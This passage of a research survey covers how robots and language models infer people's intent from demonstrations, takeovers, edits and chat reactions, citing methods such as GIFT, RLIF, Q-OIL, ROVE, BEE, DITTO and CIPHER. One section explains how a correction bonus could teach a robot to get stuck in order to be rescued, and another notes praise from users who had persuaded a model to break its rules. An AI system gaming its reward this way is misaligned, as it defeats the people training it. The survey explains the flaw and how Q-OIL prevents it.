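In the third row, the learner relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and on the old ones for everything else. Without this weighting, naming the feature did not help. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the robot which feature to look for in the new demonstrations.

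Naming the feature changed what people did. They mostly reported emphasizing it, whereas people who had watched the robot's behavior often misjudged which feature it had wrong. But naming it didn't make the work feel easier, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot first, and one of them liked having a concrete path to repair. The study's conditions were also easier than those in a real kitchen, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants all four goals in advance.

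In simulations with extra objects on the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 selected which features were worth asking about. Its instructions were to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect clearly bad results from ignoring it. This spares the owner questions about forks and apples, but an owner who has a reason to keep the cup away from the fork will never be asked about it.

### Language models that propose the intent

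A language model can also help a robot apply what it has learned to new objects. Suppose a robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop and now has to carry a glass of water past a tablet. Neither the glass of water nor the tablet appeared in the demonstrations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a language model, GPT-4o, the person's demonstrations and ordinary motions in the same scenes, such as shortest paths. The model describes the intent that distinguishes the demonstrations from the ordinary motions, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When a new object appears, the model checks whether it plays a role in that intent. If it does, the robot treats it as the corresponding object from training, and otherwise as irrelevant, without any change to the learned reward.

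The researchers tested this in four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often the reward picked the motion that the simulated person preferred from a pair. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks, placing a mug and sweeping around a spill, and by 20% in packing a backpack and filling a drawer, where appearance and wording are more misleading. For example, if the person has packed a paintbrush, comparing images points to a broomstick and comparing words points to a toothbrush, but neither links the paintbrush to molding clay. GPT-4o did worse without the inferred intent because it dismissed too many relevant objects. In a small physical test, a real robot arm packed the clay.

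Amin and colleagues report that the language model can vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent it infers, and that GIFT can't yet abstain when it is uncertain. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first would include clay. GIFT picks one description and doesn't test it against what the person does later.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) tests the proposals of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model is given one to three demonstrations and writes short programs. Each program turns a scene into goals, an order for them, and constraints such as keeping a mug upright. A robot planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would have been if the program described the person's intent. The model uses the scores to revise its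 programs, and the process repeats.

The score depends on three questions:

- Did the demonstration achieve the proposed goal?
- Was the person's strategy a good one compared with other ways of reaching that goal? A detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.
- How likely was the behavior to satisfy the constraints by accident? If only 5% of easy ways to put a mug on a coaster happen to keep it upright, one upright demonstration counts 20 to 1 in favor of the constraint.

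The researchers built 35 tasks in which objects slide around a flat board. One was to move the largest triangle to the top right and then all the others to the bottom left. They compared the method with the same model without the planner's scores, and measured how often the inferred program led to the right behavior in new scenes:

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
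| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with more complex rules, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped far more when the planner scored the programs. The method did as well as people who had watched the same videos, but only when it could offer five explanations and each person gave only one.

The method identified the intent in three of four long tidying and sorting tasks on a real robot arm, with either one demonstration or three. Its plans were right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scores, the model identified none of the four intents, and its plans were right by coincidence 10% of the time after three demonstrations.

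If someone holds a mug over a coaster, hesitates and puts it down elsewhere, as people often do, the first question in the score makes the method give the coaster a probability of zero. Zandonati and colleagues say the method can never infer a goal that no demonstration achieved, so it couldn't do what Meltzoff's toddlers did when they completed acts they had only seen fail. It can handle a person who first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster.

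### Does the model supply the person's intent or replace it?

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the robot needs some assumption that doesn't come from its owner's behavior. A language model can supply many assumptions about what people usually want, but a robot that relies on them may serve a typical owner instead of its own.

Suppose the owner always takes a detour around the laptop when carrying coffee. The language model rates "keep liquids away from electronics" as 20 times as likely as "keep everything away from this laptop". Both intents predict the same behavior with coffee, so after a hundred cups the odds are still 20 to 1, and the robot's belief about the owner's intent still comes entirely from the model. The owner then carries a dry plate and takes it around the laptop too. If only the second intent explains this detour, each such trip multiplies the odds in its favor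 by 7.39 with β at 2. After two trips, the second intent is 2.7 times as likely as the first. The robot could correct the model's guess because the second intent was on the list and the owner had an occasion to reveal it.

If the model never proposes the second intent, the robot won't infer it from any number of dry plates. Rational Inverse Reasoning reduces this risk, since poor scores prompt the model to propose something else. In its real-robot tests, the model gave no correct answers without the planner, so the model's expectations alone don't explain the results. But the researchers chose the intents in all these tests, and tidying blocks into matching bowls is the kind of goal a language model would readily suggest. Neither GIFT nor Rational Inverse Reasoning has been tested on owners with odd preferences of their own. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes about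 clay and paintbrushes, but it would have no more information about why this owner protects this laptop.

The robot could ask the owner. Rational Inverse Reasoning already weights each of its candidate programs but keeps only the best one, and Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the others to make teaching interactive. An owner who wouldn't think to mention the laptop can probably answer "Should I keep only drinks away from the laptop, or everything?"

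## What do human takeovers teach large robot policies?

The robots in the last two sections planned with an explicit reward function, so a correction could change one of its weights or add a feature. Large robot policies usually have no reward weights to change. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motion, usually as a short sequence of small actions. Developers train it mostly by behavioral cloning on demonstrations of many tasks.

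VLAs can handle a wide range of objects and scenes, but small changes can make them fail. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, scored 95% at picking up and placing objects in the workspace where researchers had tuned it. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) moved the base of the robot arm and ran two tests with the same object. π0.5 succeeded in only 10 of 30 trials in each test, and every failure was a missed grasp.

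Collecting new demonstrations for every such change is expensive. Demonstrations also rarely show how to recover from a model's own errors. Developers therefore let the model work under supervision, and a person temporarily takes over when it seems about to fail.

Suppose a VLA is carrying the coffee, and the laptop's owner takes the controls and steers the cup around the keyboard. The takeover suggests that something was wrong, its timing is evidence about when it went wrong, and the owner's steering is evidence about what to do instead. Learning methods differ mainly in which of these signals they rely on.

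### Copying the correction

The earliest methods treated the human's steering as correct. They addressed a weakness of behavioral cloning that gets worse as tasks get longer. After one error, a cloned policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make more errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy with an error rate of ε in familiar situations can make up to T² × ε errors over T steps. With one error per 1,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to more errors.

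Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, and an expert then gives the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these actions to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. The expected loss then grows only in proportion to T, if the policy can imitate the expert well in these situations and the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

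People find this kind of labeling hard. A driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds, but in DAgger the driver's steering affects the car only some of the time or not at all. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this feels like a delay in the controls and makes people overcorrect. In its version, the driver decides when to take over and when to hand back control, and the policy copies only what the driver does while in control.

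The HG-DAgger experiments used a two-lane road where a car had to weave between stationary cars. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time.

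HG-DAgger doesn't penalize the robot's actions before the takeover. It also trains the policy to copy the person's mistakes, so the policy would learn the owner's bad steering along with the detour.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has judged the situation correctly, but a car shouldn't learn to wait and then brake hard. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover itself as a reward signal, regardless of how good the correction is. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to avoid takeovers, and needs no other description of the task.

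This works only if people tend to step in when the robot acts badly. Luo and colleagues simulated people who were poor at the task themselves but judged the robot's actions by a separate, better standard. In this table, a score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert:

| Task, with the simulated person's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
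| Turning a pen in a robot hand (about 10) | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking (about 20) | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopping (about 15) | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

The timing of takeovers mattered a great deal in the pen and walking tasks. In the hopping task, even random takeovers led to a good policy, so not all of the gain there came from the person's judgment. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. This limit depends on how well the person acts for DAgger, and on either that or how good a standard they judge by, whichever is better, for RLIF.

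On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance in all trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with 95% success.

The method would suit an owner who steers the robot badly but can tell when it is moving the cup the wrong way. However, a robot that never moves also gets the best possible score, 0, unless someone intervenes to get it moving.

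### When and how people take over

RLIF's main tests used simulated people because experiments with real ones are slow. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such simulations against real takeovers. Eight people with experience of controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. These 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and people were in control for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimates of how close each state was to success to measure quality.

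They first found that people step in when progress stalls, not in response to a single bad action. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made less progress over the preceding steps. This is a problem for RLIF, which penalizes the last action before the takeover even if the real mistake came much earlier. Reinforcement learning can eventually trace the penalty back to that mistake, but doing so takes more data.

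A model based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on single actions, though neither did well. Of the moments the progress model flagged, 17.5% were real takeovers, compared with 11.4% for the single-action model and 8.4% for guessing. In the study's description of its procedure, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instructions may have contributed to the progress model's advantage.

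The study also found that people's corrections were far from optimal. After an average action during a takeover, reaching the goal would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. These results contradict HG-DAgger's assumption that corrections are worth copying. However, the measure counts only speed, so an owner who carefully took a long way around a laptop would also look suboptimal.

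Third, people often favored a different solution from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both can succeed, but a policy that copies the person while also improving by trial and error may be pushed toward both at once. The evidence is indirect. Teegavarapu and colleagues infer this from the final policy preferring other actions in the same states, although both solutions had high success rates.

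These differences affect which methods look best. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and the progress model of takeovers reproduced the resulting ranking exactly. The model based on single bad actions favored HG-DAgger too much.

### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues' proposed method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the task reward for each step that a person controls, so the robot explores similar behavior but can drop it if something else works better.

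A bonus could teach the robot to get stuck in order to be rescued. Suppose the correction is worth 0.5 in future task reward and receives a bonus of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that adds the two together values the action that led to the takeover at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An action worth 0.6 that avoided the trouble would then look worse than getting stuck.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how much reward lies ahead:

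task estimate → task reward + γ × task estimate at the next step

optimistic estimate → task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate at the next step

The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but both estimates calculate future value from the task estimate alone. The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction to 0.8 without raising the value of the actions before it. The action that led to the takeover is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.6 for avoiding trouble. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence. The policy also imitates the corrections slightly, which speeds up learning.

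On three tasks with a real arm (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of this training. The researchers then used two robot arms and trained a small network to adjust the actions of a pretrained VLA, which they left unchanged. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 trials. Without the bonus, the success rates were 0% and 30%.

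### Waiting until the operator has recovered

Taking over is harder when the robot is a humanoid with ten fingers. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and several universities, operators control a humanoid by moving their own bodies while watching through a headset. When they take over, their posture doesn't quite match the robot's and they can't feel what it touches. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull back a hand or need time to adjust.

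ROVE divides each recording into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery that completes the task. It subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points for a failure or the end of the adaptation stage. The learner therefore treats everything before the recovery as leading to failure, and only the recovery as leading to success.

The next step is to estimate the value of each situation. Averaging would be too pessimistic, because the same situation may have led to a clumsy failure in one recording and a clean recovery in another. ROVE weights the errors unequally:

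loss = τ × error² if the outcome was better than the estimate, and (1 − τ) × error² if it was worse

If one recording ends with a total of −50 and another with −500, the average is −275, but with τ at 0.9 the best estimate is −95, much closer to the total for a good recovery. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the task with their own hands, which show recoveries that robots rarely manage.

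ROVE then scores each short stretch of motion by how much it improved the situation, and labels the best 30% as good and the rest as bad. The VLA trains on every stretch with its label, and in use the robot steers toward motion labeled good. Human motion can therefore be labeled bad, such as when an operator hesitates.

Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, ROVE raised success from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of takeovers, did worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. ROVE also did better on average than RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method, which treats all human control after the adaptation stage as good.

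In a version that looked further ahead, moving the penalty from after the adaptation to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%. This fits the idea that early human actions are unreliable, but with 20 trials per version, the difference is only three trials.

### Trusting a correction joint by joint

An operator who takes over a robot to straighten a charger in front of a phone may always turn one of the arm's joints the same way, but leave another wherever is comfortable. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, with the robot maker AgiBot) measured this on a two-armed robot. Among the corrected arm's seven joints, the operator's corrections were about three times as spread out on the most variable joint as on the least variable.

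Their method again leaves the VLA unchanged. For each situation, a correction model predicts how a person would change the VLA's proposed action, and how consistent that change would be in each dimension, such as one joint at one moment. A second network adjusts the proposal to earn more reward, but must keep this quantity below a limit:

deviation = average over dimensions of (robot's action − predicted correction)² ÷ (predicted spread)²

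If the predicted spread is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, moving the first joint 0.1 away from its predicted correction adds nine times as much to the total as moving the second joint the same amount. The robot therefore stays close to the person's corrections where they agree and is freer to experiment where they vary.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two methods that also build on an unchanged VLA. RLT trains on human corrections without distinguishing between dimensions, while DSRL searches for better actions without human help. The table gives the success rates:

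| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

All methods had the same amount of robot time. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much online data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. DAgger lowered the VLA's success on the charger from 90% to 63.3%, another case where copying people made a good policy worse. Replacing the joint-by-joint limits with a single limit for all joints didn't change the charger results but sharply reduced success at hanging up the snack.

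However, an operator who always makes the same mistake would produce a tight limit around that mistake. An operator who moves a joint inconsistently may still care about that joint but find it hard to control.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Q-OIL, ROVE and BEE all cope with flawed corrections better than the early methods do. They can do so largely because something other than the correction tells them what the goal is:

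| Method | What the policy learns to achieve |
|---|---|
| DAgger and HG-DAgger | Acting as the person did |
| RLIF | Avoiding takeovers |
| Q-OIL | A success signal, for example from a classifier that detects the pen in the bowl |
| ROVE | An episode labeled as a success, in as few steps as possible |
| BEE | An operator's button press, or the overlap of cloth and target in a camera image |

In the last three rows, the researchers have already defined success. Takeovers help the robot reach it sooner, but the robot isn't inferring intent. That is reasonable for plugging in a charger, where everyone agrees on the goal, but it fails when people want something the success signal leaves out.

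Suppose the success signal is 1 when the cup reaches the table, after 10 steps over the laptop or 14 steps around it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the route over the laptop is worth 0.35 and the detour 0.23. Q-OIL's bonus would favor the detour while the owner keeps stepping in. But the bonus is meant to fade so that corrections don't bias the final policy, and here the owner wants that bias. RLIF has no success signal and would keep learning to avoid the laptop as long as the owner objected.

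A button press can convey more of the person's intent than an automatic check can. If the owner pressed the button only after trips around the laptop, BEE would learn to prefer those trips. But the robot would then be learning the preference from the owner's rating of the outcome instead of from the correction.

### Stepping in before the mistake

Another way to get better information from a takeover is to show the operator what the robot is about to do. In Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, drawn in the room. The operator takes over when the plan looks wrong and hands back control when it looks right again.

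During the takeover, the policy keeps producing plans without carrying them out. The system pairs each plan with the actions the robot actually took next from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer those actions. It uses T-REX's formula for ranked demonstrations, with the policy's imitation error in place of a reward. There is no separate success signal, and the data include at least one alternative that the person rejected.

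On real manipulation tasks with five episodes of corrections each, the method averaged 70.3% success with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, and 76.9% with a VLA, compared with 57.8%. Early takeovers alone didn't consistently help a policy that copied them, but they did help when the policy learned from pairs. For towel folding, success with pairs was 36% after late takeovers and 68% after early ones.

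Policies trained on late takeovers also sometimes backed out when nothing was wrong, because those takeovers begin with the person backing out of an error. Policies trained on early takeovers did this about a tenth as often. But the pairing method is fragile. When the researchers mixed two early episodes with three late ones, its success rates on the four tasks fell to between 0% and 20%.

### What a sentence can fix

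A person watching a robot fail can often say what went wrong. To find out when that is enough, Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs on 74 instructions that neither had trained on. The percentages are shares of the instructions that each model failed:

| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
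| Reached the right target but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Finished the first step and abandoned the next | 5% | 7% |

Their method turns a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief push in that direction and adds the push to the VLA's own actions. It can therefore help only with the third kind of failure. After the researchers moved the robot's base, one sentence per run raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 runs in both tests with the same object, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot never got past the first step.

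In simulation, replaying the corrections after failures rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. The researchers did not compare this with simply trying again. On one task, applying the correction to every attempt fixed 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes. The researchers wrote these corrections themselves, as sentences. When GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote corrections in the same format, it rescued none. It seems to have been worse than a person at judging how large the miss was and when it happened.

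The VLA learns nothing from these sentences, and each new situation needs another. Sentences are also a poor way to specify fine movements. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people draw a path or mark a point on the camera image, or give a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a draft motion, which the robot's policy refines. The researchers then used the best guided runs for DAgger-style training. After two or three rounds, the average number of interventions π0.5 needed fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

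A robot can apply what it learns from a takeover to new situations only if it works out why the person stepped in. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a takeover with the person's explanation of it. For example, the owner might steer the cup away and say, "Keep the coffee away from the laptop." A vision-language model picks out the relevant objects and writes a short program whose two main parts determine when the rule applies and how badly a motion breaks it.

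The system then tests the program against the recording. The robot's motion just before the takeover must score worse than the person's correction, and the program must raise an alarm before the point where the person stepped in. If either test fails, the model revises the program. In later use, the VLA proposes several motions, and the robot picks the one with the best predicted score.

In simulation, the method reached 84% success at placing a mug in a coffee machine after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with more corrections. From one correction, the method learned a rule to avoid the machine's steam handle, and the rule prevented a collision in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the robot toward the handle. On real tasks, robots using the method completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

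This method relies heavily on the owner's explanation, so it would have far less information from an owner who can't say why they took over. Passing the tests doesn't prove the rule is right, because a broader rule may fit the same takeover. Even with the right rule, the robot can't avoid the laptop unless it considers a motion that goes around it.

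## What can a language model learn from users' informal reactions?

The last robot system needed an owner who would explain each takeover. People who use chatbots often explain themselves without a request to do so. They paste in an old email as a model, rewrite a draft, or complain that an answer is too long. These reactions resemble the signals that robots receive, and they leave similar gaps:

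| What the user does | Counterpart with a robot arm | What the system still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares emails they have written | Demonstration | Which features of the writing matter |
| Edits a draft | Push on the arm | Why they made the change |
| Writes "I said YES or NO only" | Spoken correction | When the rule applies |
| Repeats or rephrases the request | Another push | Whether the answer or the first request was at fault |
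| Leaves | No more pushes | Whether they are satisfied or have given up |

A language model can often act on a user's complaint in its next answer, whereas a robot has to translate the complaint into motion. It is harder for the model to retain what it learned after the conversation ends and apply it only where it is relevant.

### Writing samples as demonstrations

Many people who can't describe their writing style have sent emails that show it. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten writing samples. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, tends to overfit when there are so few.

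Their method, DITTO, turns the samples into many comparisons. It fine-tunes the model briefly and has it answer the same prompts. DITTO assumes that the person's text is better than the model's, and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair the person's text with the current model's, 20% pair it with an earlier version's, and 10% pair texts from two versions of the model. Training then uses the noisy rationality formula for two options to make the better text more likely relative to the worse one.

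D-REX ranked robot demonstrations automatically in much the same way, and DITTO has the same weakness. If someone always buries the main request in the last paragraph of an email, DITTO treats this habit as what they want.

In a study with 16 people writing emails, DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, 23.9 points higher than that of putting the samples in a prompt, and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants wrote themselves. Most of DITTO's advantage over written instructions seems to come from the training method rather than from using examples instead of instructions, because the last two figures differ by only 4 points.

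*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025), a successor to DITTO, leaves the model unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, along with the model's failed attempts and explanations of what was wrong with them. With GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, this often beat DITTO by a wide margin, although the researchers suspect that Claude had already seen some of the test writing during training.

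### Edits as corrections

An edit shows both what the system wrote and what the person wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits. It measures the user's effort by the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they would have to insert, delete or replace. The aim is to keep the total low over time.

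Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. The user edits a draft, for example by turning a paragraph into bullet points.
2. A language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit.
3. The system stores this description with a numerical summary of the task.
4. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

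If the user changes very little, CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft, because a model asked to explain a tiny edit would wrongly conclude that the user has no preferences. Users can also read and correct the descriptions, which they can't do with a reward encoded in a neural network.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the source, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails about personal problems. The user edited CIPHER's drafts less than those of the other methods tested, and CIPHER's descriptions of the user's preferences were similar to the true ones.

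But this user edited a draft whenever it failed a yes-or-no check against the preference. Real people also edit to fix facts, and they may accept a draft they dislike because changing it is too much work. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) criticizes the yes-or-no check as ambiguous and instead infers preferences from the user's own writing, refining its description of them step by step. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making people write summaries from scratch would probably worsen their experience.

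### Reactions in chat logs

Complaining in a chat takes less effort than rewriting a draft, and the chat logs already exist. Estimates of how much feedback they contain vary widely. According to *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the WildFeedback project found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled whole conversations by hand and found much more. The conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS, whose users were mainly testing and comparing models. Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 users' second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS.

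The hand-labeled figures overstate how common feedback is. The WildChat sample contained only conversations with a second message, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples. Still, people who continue a conversation often do so because something was wrong or missing.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted negative signals in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant:

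| Reaction | Count |
|---|---|
| Repeating a request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing a request | 4,773 |
| Replying too soon to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

Users repeat or rephrase requests more than 200 times as often as they click "dislike". These reactions are weaker evidence of dissatisfaction, since someone may repeat a request to get a second version of an answer they liked.

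Detecting feedback automatically is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every message in Liu and colleagues' conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Even human labelers didn't always agree. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.60 when they also named the type of feedback.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether 26 models could predict a user's reaction before seeing it. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It correctly predicted 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. All 26 models overestimated users' satisfaction. A model that the researchers trained on real reactions correctly predicted 72.4% of the bad reactions.

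Models can also miss a user's change of mind. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that models rarely detect when a new message implicitly conflicts with an earlier one unless asked to. They usually treat the new message as a natural continuation.

### Praise, complaints and what they contain

The simplest way to use these reactions is to encourage answers that users praised and discourage those they complained about. But Liu and colleagues found that praise is rare, and that some of it comes from users who have just persuaded a model to break its rules. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common whether users praised, complained or did neither, so they don't explain the complaints. Training on praise and complaints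 alone gave mixed results.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one based only on the original request and one that also used the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 examples of each kind. As a control, they also used new answers to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results for the WildChat data:

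| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped both models on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions written by researchers, but hurt both on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. With the LMSYS data, the complaints helped one model on MT-Bench, made no real difference to the other, and again hurt both on WildBench.

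Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted examples may help only with easier tasks. Another possible explanation is that the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes. If someone asks for a plot and then for a y-axis label, the new training example pairs the original request with a labeled plot, so the model learns to add something the request didn't mention. This can help when a request is vague, but WildBench requests tend to be detailed, so guessing may lead the model away from what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

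A third possibility is that the automated judges were wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user account. A model then revised the flawed answers with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

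Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose those made without feedback more often than those made with it. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, it chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. This seems to be because the revisions made without feedback contained more changes to style.

This is good evidence that automated judges can undervalue feedback. It doesn't show that Liu and colleagues' trained models were better than their scores, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. With real users' feedback, they found similar gains, but the automated check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human labels.

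### Scoring the same answer twice

Writing a new answer changes many things the user never complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by keeping the original answer and asking how the user's reply changes the model's view of each token in it. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a conversation, the answer the user received and the user's next message.
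2. Calculate how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given the conversation so far.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt as guidance, and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Train the model to make each token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The learning signal for each token is:

signal = log (probability with the user's reply in view ÷ probability without it)

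In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the probabilities of the first two tokens change like this:

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.60 | 0.66 | log 1.1 = +0.10 |
| "," | 0.50 | 0.02 | log 0.04 = −3.22 |

Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model learns to stop after the first word. A "dislike" click would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part. The method doesn't need a separate reward model or a rewritten answer. The researchers call it self-distillation because the model is in effect learning from itself.

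If the user had asked for 27 × 4 instead, the two sets of probabilities would have been nearly the same, and the model would have learned almost nothing. This makes the method fairly robust to changes of subject.

Kleine Buening and colleagues relate the signal to a hidden reward. They assume that users choose replies by noisy rationality and that the model updates on those replies by Bayes' rule. The average signal for an answer then equals its reward minus a normalization term, which also depends on the answer. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user writes next, that advantage raises the reward and the normalization term equally, so the signal doesn't change. Even under these ideal assumptions, then, replies reveal only the part of the reward that affects what people write.

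The method relies on the model's interpretation of the complaint. If the model misinterprets what the user objected to, training reinforces the mistake.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 user replies. They also trained one model on the same number of random WildChat conversations:

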